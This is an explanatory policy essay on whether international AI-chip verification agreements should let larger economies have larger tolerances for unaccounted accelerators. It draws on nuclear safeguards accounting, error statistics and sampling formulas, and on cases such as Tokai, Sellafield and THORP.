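# Should a state's tolerance for unaccounted AI chips grow with its economy?

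## What a tolerance for unaccounted chips is, and why the size of a state matters

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI by tracking the hardware it uses. That hardware is mostly accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Frontier development takes thousands of these chips, they are expensive, and few companies can make them, so inspectors could count them more easily than algorithms or ideas. Any such agreement needs a rule for unaccounted chips, meaning chips that should exist according to the records but that nobody can match to a known holder and place. A state's tolerance is the number of unaccounted chips it is allowed under the agreement. Whether larger economies should have a larger tolerance is an open question.

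Suppose inspectors cannot find 1% of a state's chips. That is 100,000 chips in a state with 10 million, and 200 in a state with 20,000. The two states' records are equally accurate, but the number of chips that might be missing is very different. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a hundred high-end accelerators fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable external cooling, so the smaller state's missing chips would fit in two containers. The larger state's would be enough for one of the biggest data centers in the world.

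No agreement of this kind is in force, and governments are not close to one. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that in September 2026 the two countries were discussing a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would be a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into server rooms.

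### How the accounting would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, or 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A faster chip counts as more than one H100e.

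To set a baseline for the accounting, each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster of chips above a set size, move the chips into declared facilities, and hand over a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar process of locating chips at a starting date through self-reports and inspections, then monitoring them with cameras or on-chip security features. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

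Under the MIRI draft, a state would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the server room. A broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction. To check the register, inspectors could use a method that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) takes from earlier work on compute monitoring. They would pick a random sample of serial numbers from the register, ask the operator to show them those chips, and confirm that each one is there. They would also count the chips in server rooms and search the rest of the building for chips that the operator never listed.

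The next step, reconciliation, compares the number of chips a state should hold with the number inspectors can find. If a state held 1,000,000 chips at its last count and has since bought 300,000, exported 50,000 and destroyed 100,000 under supervision, it should hold 1,150,000. If inspectors can find only 1,138,500, then 11,500 chips, or 1%, are unaccounted for.

The two totals would rarely match, mostly for mundane reasons. Companies scrap failed boards without telling anyone, bankrupt firms sell their servers to resellers, thieves take some, and clerks enter a shipment twice. Smuggling is a larger problem, and it makes two states' records wrong. The state that officially bought the chips shows a shortfall, and the state that received them has chips that no register contains. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into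 China through 2025. Consumer graphics cards can also do some of the same work as AI chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so two honest officials could count the same warehouse and get different totals.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear safeguards are the usual reference point for schemes like this, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has states divide their nuclear sites into accounting areas. For each area, the operator calculates a book inventory by taking the last measured inventory, adding what came in and subtracting what went out. The operator then measures what is physically there. The book inventory minus the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for (MUF). According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), MUF does not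 in itself indicate that anyone has diverted material, but it does estimate how much might have been available for diversion. The IAEA measures the danger separately, using the significant quantity (SQ), which is the amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium the SQ is 8 kg, whether a state has one research reactor or a large reprocessing industry.

According to the handbook, the IAEA normally expects a MUF of zero where nuclear material comes as separate items. It expects a non-zero MUF where plants handle material in bulk, because measurements are uncertain and because of the nature of the process. Chips are separate items, so they can be counted rather than measured. On a strict reading of the analogy, the acceptable number of missing chips is therefore zero in every state, regardless of the size of its economy.

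That reading is probably too strict. Companies sold millions of accelerators on the open market before any treaty register existed, and unregistered chips are hard to audit. But the distinction suggests that chip discrepancies will come mainly from bad or missing records, which a state can improve, and much less from measurement limits it can't change. This weakens any argument that large states deserve leeway because error is unavoidable.

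A clean balance also doesn't rule out undeclared chips, because MUF compares records with holdings and so misses material that was never recorded. Baker recounts how safeguards designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Unaccounted chips should therefore be distinguished from a hidden reserve, meaning undeclared chips that a government could gather and use in secret. Many unaccounted chips will be in landfill, and part of a hidden reserve may never have appeared in any ledger. Sellers' records help because comparing them with a state's declarations can reveal chips that a factory shipped to the state but the state never declared.

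### Three numbers that share a name

People use "tolerance" for at least three different numbers, and much of the dispute over scaling comes from running them together.

A *detection goal* is the smallest hidden quantity that inspectors aim to find with a stated probability, such as 10,000 H100e with 90% probability within a year. To set one, negotiators have to decide how many secret chips would be dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this approach and aims to catch violations that involve thousands of AI chips over multiple months, whichever state commits them. Baker sets a vaguer goal, that "not many" chips are in use at undeclared locations. Baker also warns that if inspectors split the job into parts, such as under-reported production, theft in transit and faked destruction, the margin of error for each part has to be smaller than the margin for the whole,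 because the margins add up.

An *alarm threshold* is the size of discrepancy above which inspectors must investigate. It depends on how much error the records normally contain. If it is too low, inspectors spend their time on clerical errors, and if it is too high, they mistake a real diversion for a clerical error. A discrepancy above the threshold is not itself a violation, but it could still have serious consequences for the state. Under the Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), exporters would withhold large quantities of state-of-the-art chips from any state that inspectors had not found compliant with safeguards, so states would care a great deal about false alarms.

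A *permitted allowance* is the quantity of chips that a state may lawfully leave undeclared or uninspected. These chips are exempt rather than lost, either because monitoring them would cost more than it is worth or because their owners are hobbyists and small laboratories. Similarly, states can ask the IAEA to exempt material from nuclear safeguards.

The argument that a large state needs a larger tolerance is usually about the alarm threshold, while the reply that 100,000 hidden chips are dangerous anywhere is about the detection goal. These positions are compatible as long as the ordinary discrepancy is well below the dangerous quantity. With a detection goal of 10,000 chips, this is true of the state with 20,000 chips, where a 1% error is 200 chips. In the state with 10 million, a 1% error is 100,000 chips, ten times the detection goal. An alarm set at 10,000 would go off at every reconciliation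 there, and one set above 100,000 would let the government remove 10,000 chips without setting it off. No threshold avoids both problems, so either the state has to keep better records or inspectors have to rely on other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers.

### What a tolerance could scale with

If a tolerance is to differ between states, it has to be based on some measure of each state. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the obvious candidate because statisticians already publish it and a government would find it hard to falsify for this purpose. But GDP is only a proxy for the number of chips a state holds. A small economy that hosts foreign companies' data centers could hold far more chips than a large economy that rents its computing from abroad.

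Population is a worse guide to how many chips a state will lose. The case for using it is moral. If an allowance is a benefit, one might want to share it out per person.

A state's chip stock, meaning all the accelerators in the state regardless of who owns them, is closer to the source of the errors. But a tolerance based on the chip stock grows with the thing the agreement is trying to control. If the figure comes from the state's own declaration, the government can also get a larger tolerance by registering chips that do not exist.

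The remaining candidate is measured accounting uncertainty, or how far off a state's books turn out to be when inspectors test them. It suits an alarm threshold better than the other candidates do, but it would reward worse bookkeeping with a larger tolerance unless the agreement fixed a standard of accuracy in advance.

The case for scaling the tolerance is that a state with 10 million chips will lose track of more of them through honest error than a state with 20,000. A single small tolerance for all states would therefore keep the large state under permanent suspicion. Large states' signatures also matter most, and these states will not sign a rule they expect to break every quarter.

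The argument against letting the tolerance grow with a state's economy is that the harm a hidden stock of chips can do depends on its size, and hardly at all on how many other chips the state has. Such a tolerance would therefore let the states best able to use hidden chips keep the most of them.

Scher and colleagues' own arithmetic gives a feel for the size of this worry. By their estimate, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the point above which their treaty would prohibit a training run. At the same efficiency, 200 chips would take about 58 days, and 100,000 chips under three hours. (No real cluster of 100,000 would stay that efficient, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.)

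### What existing drafts do

The MIRI draft sets the same threshold for every state. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity or the equivalent memory, whether in one place or linked by a fast network, has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller sets may stay outside. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues give two other main reasons for the figure. Prohibited training on so few chips would be impractically slow, and smaller clusters are steadily harder to find. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to locate, one with 10,000 probably is too, one with 1,000 is uncertain, and anything below 100 may be quite difficult. None of these reasons depends on the size of the state. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and allow that the threshold might have to drop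 to 8.

They let the rules vary in other ways. Inspectors could treat a military data center differently from a commercial one, and the initial consolidation could come in stages, with clusters above 100,000 H100e declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. But they write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". They were answering people who would track only new chips because new production will soon far exceed the old stock. Applying the point to large and small states extends their argument, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

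Other proposals choose different numbers but also keep them fixed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in eight proposals. Four leave the figure open because they deal with verification methods and stop short of a complete agreement. The other four set fixed limits on training runs, and three of these also limit processing speed. Converted at the H100's 16-bit rate, the speed at which licensing or monitoring begins is 16 H100e in the MIRI draft, about 100 in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and about 1,000 in one by Anthony Aguirre. None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are. No published proposal appears to scale a tolerance, in any of the three senses, with the size of a state's economy. The thresholds in the comparison also apply to clusters and training runs, not to the number of chips a whole state may fail to account for.

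The closest thing to a national number in regulation was an import cap in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a fixed allocation of around 50,000 H100e for each country in the middle tier, which covered most of the world, with more available under strict licensing. The basic allocation did not depend on GDP. The cap limited purchases, however, and did not set a limit on how many chips a country could lose.

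Applying the same threshold to every cluster can still produce very unequal national totals. Suppose one state has 50,000 firms, laboratories and individuals that each own 10 H100e, and another has 100 such owners. Every owner is under the MIRI threshold, so the first state lawfully holds 500,000 H100e outside monitored facilities and the second holds 1,000. In effect, the allowance has scaled with the economy without anyone deciding that it should. The draft forbids owners to pool or network these chips into larger clusters, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Whether that is enough depends partly on how well training works across scattered sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes, to be safe, that such training will lose little efficiency, and concludes that verification has to reach small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and colleagues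 expect few loose chips to remain once states have cataloged the clusters, and Article V of their draft, which covers the consolidation of chips, sets no ceiling on the national total.

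## How accounting error grows with the size of a stock

Large states would want a higher alarm threshold because they expect to make more honest mistakes. If one state has a hundred times as many chips as another, some kinds of error will be a hundred times as large, and others only ten times as large. Nuclear accountants worked out the reason for this difference decades ago, and most of their mathematics applies to chips, though with different numbers.

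### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

Written out in full, the IAEA's equation for material unaccounted for has four terms:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. MUF was 11,500 chips in the earlier example of a state that should have held 1,150,000. MUF is negative when the operator finds more than the books show.

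In a nuclear plant the four terms come from weighing and chemical analysis, and each contains some error. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the accountant's task is to notice when the whole distribution of results has shifted. The spread of that distribution is its standard deviation, σMUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add up, including the variances of the terms that the equation subtracts:

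σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²

In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues treat the measured balance as roughly normally distributed because it combines many separate measurements.

To get from σMUF to a detectable loss, inspectors have to decide how many false alarms they will put up with and how reliably they want to catch a real loss. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, used a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so an alarm threshold of 1.645 σMUF goes off in 5% of honest balances. Now suppose that someone has removed a quantity E. The results scatter as widely as before, but around E instead of zero. For 95% of them to land above the threshold, E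 has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations beyond it:

E = (1.645 + 1.645) × σMUF = 3.29 × σMUF

A loss equal to the alarm threshold would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. With these probabilities, the smallest detection goal that accounting alone can meet is twice the alarm threshold.

The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary lists the σMUF to expect from each type of plant, as a fraction of its throughput (the material that passes through it in the period). The fraction is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For separate stores of scrap it is 4%, and for separate stores of waste 25%. Putting this fraction into the formula gives

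E = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

which comes to 246 kg of plutonium, or about 30 significant quantities, for Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho.

The multiplier of 3.29 is a policy choice. If inspectors want false alarms in only 1% of honest balances, it rises to 3.97. Burr and colleagues put the usual alarm threshold at two to three standard deviations. At three, fewer than one honest balance in 700 sets off the alarm, but the loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability rises to 4.65 σMUF. A higher threshold protects more honest states from false accusations but lets larger losses go undetected. Whatever the multiplier, E stays proportional to σMUF as the stock grows.

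### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Burr and colleagues describe each measurement with a simple model:

measured value = true value × (1 + S + R)

R is the random error, which differs from item to item. S is the systematic error, which is the same for every item an operator measures under the same calibration.

Suppose an operator weighs 1 kg cans on a scale with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.1%. The random error is about 10 g per can, but some cans read heavy and others light, so the errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of cans. The systematic error is just 1 g per can, but it always points the same way. For 100 cans, each kind of error contributes 100 g to the uncertainty of the total. For 10,000 cans, the random error contributes 1 kg and the systematic error 10 kg. In general, for N items of mass m, the two contributions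 are

random: √N × m × (relative random error)

systematic: N × m × (relative systematic error)

This is why Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, estimate random and systematic error separately. Weighing every can ten times would reduce the random error but not the systematic error. Recalibrating the scale between cans would help more, because each can would have its own calibration error and these errors would partly cancel too. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Materials Accounting in Integrated Safeguards Systems for Reprocessing Plants*, studied a store that could hold 9,900 kg of dissolved plutonium in dozens of tanks. The uncertainty in the total was between 5.4 and 10.9 kg, depending on whether the operator recalibrated the instrument after each measurement.

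Reardon and colleagues modeled three plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium, with throughputs of 200, 400 and 600 tons a year. They scaled the plant up by doubling or tripling the number of batches, without changing the operator's instruments. If all the error had been random, σMUF would have risen from 596 kg at the smallest plant to about 1,030 kg at the largest. It rose to 1,781 kg, almost exactly three times the smallest plant's figure, so nearly all the error must have been systematic.

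The dangerous quantity at all three plants was 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in 2,500 kg of the plants' uranium. If inspectors measured the fuel pellets about as well as the operator did, the probability of detecting a loss of that size was 90.5% at the smallest plant, 50.1% at the middle one and 26.5% at the largest. Even under the study's most optimistic assumptions about instruments, the probability at the largest plant was only 31.8%.

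Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985), in *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, found the same pattern in simulated reprocessing plants. At a plant that processed 1,000 tons of fuel a year, inspectors could detect the abrupt removal of 17 kg of plutonium with 95% probability. They could detect 1.7 kg at a plant with a tenth of the capacity and a tenth of the plutonium in process. Gupta and colleagues attribute this mainly to systematic error in measuring what enters the plant. But when they gave the small plant as much plutonium in process as the large one, the detectable loss rose to about 8 kg. The error grew with the amount of material to be measured, and the plant's nominal capacity was a poor guide to that amount. GDP would probably be a poor guide to a state's chip errors for a similar reason.

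These studies support the claim that error grows in proportion to size when the measuring methods stay the same. They give less support to the idea that inspectors should accept larger losses at larger plants, because the researchers responded to the larger error by trying to shrink it. Hakkila and colleagues calculated that inspectors would have a 26% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a week from the 9,900 kg store, and a 99% chance if the store held 1,000 kg. They suggested that a plant could manage with the smaller store if it passed its plutonium straight to a neighboring facility. Gupta and colleagues looked at balancing the books every ten working days instead of once a year. At the largest plant, this reduced the detectable loss from more than 350 kg to between 17 and 28 kg, depending on how slowly the thief worked.

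### Why chips are different

Operators count chips instead of weighing them, so the errors in a chip register are mostly mistakes and omissions. The IAEA leaves mistakes out of its estimates of measurement error, and it statistically evaluates material unaccounted for (MUF) only at places that handle material in bulk. The 1% that it allows for plutonium reprocessing reflects how well chemists could measure plutonium in liquids and powders, so it is no precedent for a 1% tolerance on chips.

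The simplest model is that every chip has a 1% chance of going missing from the records, independently of all the others, and that inspectors know this. In a stock of 10 million they would expect 100,000 missing chips. The standard deviation around that figure is

√(10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 315 chips

In a stock of 100,000 chips, inspectors would expect 1,000 to be missing, with a standard deviation of 31. This stock is a hundred times smaller than the stock of 10 million, but its standard deviation is only ten times smaller. Inspectors could subtract the expected loss and set the alarm on the remainder. By the 3.29 rule, they could detect the removal of about 1,035 chips from the stock of 10 million, even with 100,000 others missing for innocent reasons. A high loss rate does not stop inspectors from meeting a detection goal of 10,000 chips, as long as they can predict the rate.

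They probably can't predict the loss rate that well. Suppose their estimate of it has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. An error in the rate applies to every chip in the state at once, so it doesn't average out across chips. The uncertainty is 50,000 chips in the larger stock and 500 in the smaller, and the smallest detectable losses are about 164,500 and 1,645 chips.

Assuming that chips go missing independently also understates the error, because they disappear in groups, such as a pallet or the contents of a bankrupt data center. If they go missing in lots of 100, the standard deviation is ten times what it would be if they went missing one at a time, though it still grows with the square root of the stock.

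| How chips go missing | Standard deviation, stock of 100,000 | Standard deviation, stock of 10 million | Smallest detectable loss, stock of 100,000 | Smallest detectable loss, stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singly, at a known rate of 1% | 31 | 315 | 104 | 1,035 |
| In lots of 100, at a known rate of 1% | 315 | 3,150 | 1,035 | 10,350 |
| At a rate uncertain by half a percentage point | 500 | 50,000 | 1,645 | 164,500 |

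Only the last row supports a tolerance that grows in proportion to the stock. A state that asks for such a tolerance is in effect claiming that nobody knows its loss rate. That may well be true at first. The high end of Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips smugglers took to China is more than five times the low end. But a state can learn more about its loss rate.

To meet a detection goal of 10,000 chips in a stock of 10 million, inspectors need to know the innocent loss rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. In a stock of 100,000, they need to know it only to within 3 points, a very loose requirement. A single detection goal for every state would therefore require inspectors to know the larger state's loss rate a hundred times more precisely, which seems to be the main burden that a uniform rule puts on large states.

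They could probably also afford the burden. One way to learn the loss rate is to pick chips at random from sellers' records and trace what became of them. If the true rate were 1%, tracing about 400 chips would be enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point, 10,000 chips to within a tenth of a point, and 107,000 chips to within 0.03 points. The number of chips needed hardly depends on the size of the stock. Even if tracing cost $1,000 a chip, the largest audit would cost about $107 million, while 10 million H100s at 2025 prices would cost around $300 billion.

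The audit works only if investigators find out what happened to the missing chips. If they only count them, the estimate of innocent losses will include any chips the government has taken. Suppose a government hides 50,000 chips before the first balance. Inspectors will find that 1.5% of the stock is missing instead of 1%, and may conclude that 1.5% is normal for that state. Gupta and colleagues' test has the same weakness because it relies on a run of balances without theft. They assumed 20 of these, a full year's worth, before each simulated theft. They also warn that the test may become less sensitive if the thief alternates between removing material and returning some of it.

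Real errors will often grow faster than the square root of the stock but more slowly than the stock itself. Suppose 100 companies share the 10 million chips equally, and each has its own record-keeping system with an uncertainty of 0.5%. If these uncertainties are independent, they partly cancel, and the national uncertainty falls from 50,000 chips to 5,000. If a few cloud companies own most of the chips, or every company relies on the same faulty registry, the uncertainty will be closer to 50,000. So a state's error depends partly on how many independent record-keeping systems it has, which can't be inferred from its GDP or chip stock.

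Large states do have a separate complaint about false alarms. If inspectors balance the books of each data center separately, a state with more data centers gets more chances to fail. Reardon and colleagues give the relation for repeated balances, and it works for separate sites too:

overall false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − rate per balance)ⁿ

where n is the number of balances. With a 5% rate at each of 100 sites, an honest state would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the national rate at 5%, inspectors would have to raise each site's alarm threshold from 1.645 to 3.28 standard deviations. With 10,000 sites it would be about 4.41. A large state therefore has a fair claim to somewhat higher thresholds at each site, but a hundredfold increase in sites justifies raising them by only about a third.

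A percentage written into a treaty may also outlast the conditions that justified it. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency has never revised the plant-by-plant error fractions it set in the 1970s, although they reflect what operators could achieve decades ago. It does regularly update its targets for individual measuring methods, using a database that pairs operators' declarations with inspectors' measurements and goes back more than 30 years. An AI agreement could similarly pair sellers' records with owners' declarations and tighten the alarm threshold as the differences shrank. The first thresholds might need to be generous, because nobody has yet tested a national chip register and, as Bonner and colleagues note, measurement errors often turn out larger than the known sources of error would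 predict.

### Checking a sample of the register

A government that wants to hold back chips can keep truthful records and hope that the missing chips are mistaken for honest accounting errors. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for) and warns that detection is unlikely where inventories are very large. The government can also falsify the register so that chips it has removed still appear to be in their racks. The books then balance, so no alarm threshold on MUF will reveal the removal, and inspectors have to check the chips in person.

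They don't have to look at all of them. Suppose a register has N entries, of which d are false, and inspectors check n entries at random. Each false entry has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. If inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, then

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA uses this formula to plan its inspections and rounds the answer up. With β at 5%, the answer is roughly three times N/d, so it depends on the fraction of entries that are false.

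| Entries in the register | False entries to catch | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 million | 100 | about 295,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | about 29,900 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 3,000 |

If inspectors insist on catching 100 false entries in both states, they need a hundred times as many checks in the larger one. If they let that number, d, grow in proportion to the stock, to 10,000, they need about the same number of checks in both. At 200 checks a day, the larger state would take one inspector about 1,475 days with d fixed at 100, but 15 days with d at 10,000. The difference is substantial, given that IAEA inspectors spend thousands of days a year in nuclear facilities worldwide.

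The drawback is that a larger loss can go undetected. With 3,000 checks in a register of 10 million chips, inspectors would have a 26% chance of catching 1,000 false entries and a 3% chance of catching 100. But if negotiators decide that the dangerous quantity is 10,000 chips, 3,000 checks are enough for the largest state in the example, and about 30 are enough for the state with 100,000 chips. In that case, inspection effort is a poor reason to let any state's detection goal rise above 10,000 chips. Effort matters much more if the goal is a few hundred chips.

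These figures assume that a single false entry is enough to reveal deception. Real registers also contain honest mistakes. If 0.1% of entries are wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 3,000 will turn up about three of them. Inspectors can investigate each one, but if they can't tell innocent errors from deliberate ones, they have to test whether the overall error rate is too high. Telling a rate of 0.2% from a normal rate of 0.1%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 95% chance of detection, would take roughly 16,000 checks. In a register of 10 million chips, the extra 0.1% is 10,000 chips. Finding that discrepancy therefore takes about five times as many checks as it would without honest errors. Better records would reduce the number of checks by lowering the rate of honest errors.

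What inspectors count as one item also matters. Suppose they sample servers that should each contain eight chips. If a government took 10,000 chips by emptying 1,250 servers, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 servers to have a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If it took one chip from each of 10,000 servers, checking about 375 would be enough, but only if inspectors opened the servers and counted the chips. Reardon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nuclear material. In their example of 4,000 items, inspectors need 39 careful measurements if their quick test can miss the removal of up to 40% of an item, but only five if it can miss no more than 5%, because a thief then has to tamper with many more items to get the same amount.

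Reardon and colleagues also point out that someone can tamper with an item after inspectors have verified it. Chips are at least as easy to move as fuel rods, so an operator might show inspectors a rack on Monday and move it to another building by Wednesday to stand in for missing chips. Inspectors can make this harder by recording serial numbers and visiting several sites at once.

Sampling the register will not reveal chips that the state never declared. If a government leaves 50,000 chips out of a register of 10 million, inspectors could check all 10 million entries and find every one correct. To catch the missing 50,000, they would have to count the chips that came in using the sellers' records instead of the government's.

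## What nuclear plants showed about tolerances that grow with throughput

Nobody has tried a tolerance for missing chips, but nuclear inspectors once let the tolerance for missing plutonium grow with the size of the plant. Most of the evidence on how this went comes from reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium in it, and mixed-oxide (MOX) plants, which blend plutonium with uranium to make new fuel.

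The 246 kg figure for the smallest detectable loss at Rokkasho comes from a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990, when Japan was still planning the plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes the calculation, which used the 3.29 formula and assumed a 1% error, 800 tons of spent fuel a year and one full inventory a year. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity (SQ), or 8 kg of plutonium, within a month. Miller's result was more than 30 times that amount.

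On these figures, the alarm threshold would be 123 kg. The alarm would go off in 5% of years at a plant that had lost no plutonium, and in about 6% at a plant that had lost 8 kg, enough for one bomb. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing from the yearly balance about whether that much was missing.

Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plutonium that would pass through Rokkasho in a year, so a 1% error is about ten times the quantity that matters. The detection goal in the earlier example, 10,000 chips in a state with 10 million, is also 0.1% of the total.

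### A goal that followed the instruments

The IAEA knew it could not meet the one-SQ goal at large plants by accounting alone, so it adopted a looser standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurement techniques could detect at each plant. The formula was the one Miller used, so the goal rose in proportion to throughput. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) puts the output of a small German plant at Karlsruhe at around 300 kg of plutonium a year. With a 1% error, the formula gives a goal of about 10 kg there. It gives about 28 kg for Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai, which could process 90 tons of fuel a year, and 246 kg for Rokkasho.

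A plant that handles less than about 243 kg of plutonium a year could meet the fixed goal of 8 kg with a 1% error. Above that size, the looser goal accepted a larger undetected loss with each extra ton of capacity. In effect, the agency used a measure of accounting error, which is a sensible basis for an alarm threshold, as a detection goal. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the agency should have designed safeguards to meet its standard instead of lowering it to what its safeguards could achieve.

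The IAEA then dropped the accountancy verification goal from its revised inspection criteria in 1991, and left it out of its 2001 glossary. Some people saw this as an attempt to tighten standards, since one SQ was now the only stated goal. Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to hide how little conventional accounting could detect.

Both readings have some merit. The 2001 glossary still lists the expected error for each type of plant, so the agency did not conceal the underlying numbers. But the agency dropped the looser goal, and with it an official statement that a loss of 246 kg might escape detection. Such a loss was no easier to detect afterward, because the expected error for reprocessing stayed at 1%.

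### Discrepancies that lasted for years

Large discrepancies did occur. The accounts by Lyman and by Kuperman and colleagues are critical of plutonium fuel, but many of their figures come from governments, operators and official inspectors.

| Plant | Plutonium | In SQs | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 69 kg by 1994 | 8.6 | Built up from 1988; under 10 kg by November 1996 |
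| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg, then 59 kg after a revision | 26, then 7 | Built up from 1977; Japan disclosed it in January 2003 |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kg in an audit published in 2005 | 3.7 | The operator denied that anyone had removed material |
| THORP reprocessing plant, Sellafield | 190 kg in a leak | 24 | Eight months to notice, another month to find |

At the Tokai fuel plant, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets used to handle it. The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its error was about 15%, which is more than 10 kg for the 69 kg of missing plutonium. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

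Inspectors wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes. According to Kuperman and colleagues, less than 10 kg but more than one SQ was still missing at the end.

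The discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant, by contrast, was the gap between the plutonium that reactor operators were thought to have shipped and the plutonium that the plant measured. It came to nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months after disclosing it, Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes that hold the fuel, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

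If the plant's errors had been random and about 1% a year, they would have mostly canceled, leaving a total of roughly 14 kg after 25 years. The actual figure was about 15 times that, so most of the error must have been systematic. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of the plant's records found a separate bias for each type of reactor that sent it fuel. Inspectors can correct for a bias once they have identified it, but until they do, a yearly discrepancy averaging about one SQ can add up to 26 over 25 years.

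British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield, defended its 29.6 kg discrepancy by saying that its accounting methods followed approved international practice. That amount of plutonium is enough for three bombs, but by the IAEA's 1% standard for reprocessing, it is a normal error for a site that handles about 3 tons a year. Whether the discrepancy looks normal also depends on the throughput it is divided by. Lyman's 2005 paper attributes it to Sellafield in general, while the 2014 paper places it at the site's MOX plant, where it would be a larger share of throughput than for the whole site. Under a percentage rule, an operator could make a discrepancy look smaller by choosing a larger unit to report on.

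The leak at THORP accidentally tested the plant's material accounting, because plutonium really had left the process. A pipe broke next to one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material, and 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel leaked out. The accountants took eight months to notice, but they did so before anyone read a warning from the safety instruments, several of which were broken. If the plant had been running at its full 900 tons a year, Miller's formula would put the smallest loss detectable with 95% probability at 277 kg. A yearly balance would have had roughly a 73% chance of detecting a loss of 190 kg.

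In 2001 BNFL and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, BNFL wrote that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Euratom had its own access to the plant's data, but there is no sign that its inspectors found the leak any sooner than BNFL did.

A plant's books can also understate how much material it holds. When the MOX plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the cleanup had recovered 22 kg, and officials expected as much as 39 kg. A thief could remove an unrecorded surplus like this without creating any shortfall. The equivalent for chips would be a warehouse that holds more chips than its register lists.

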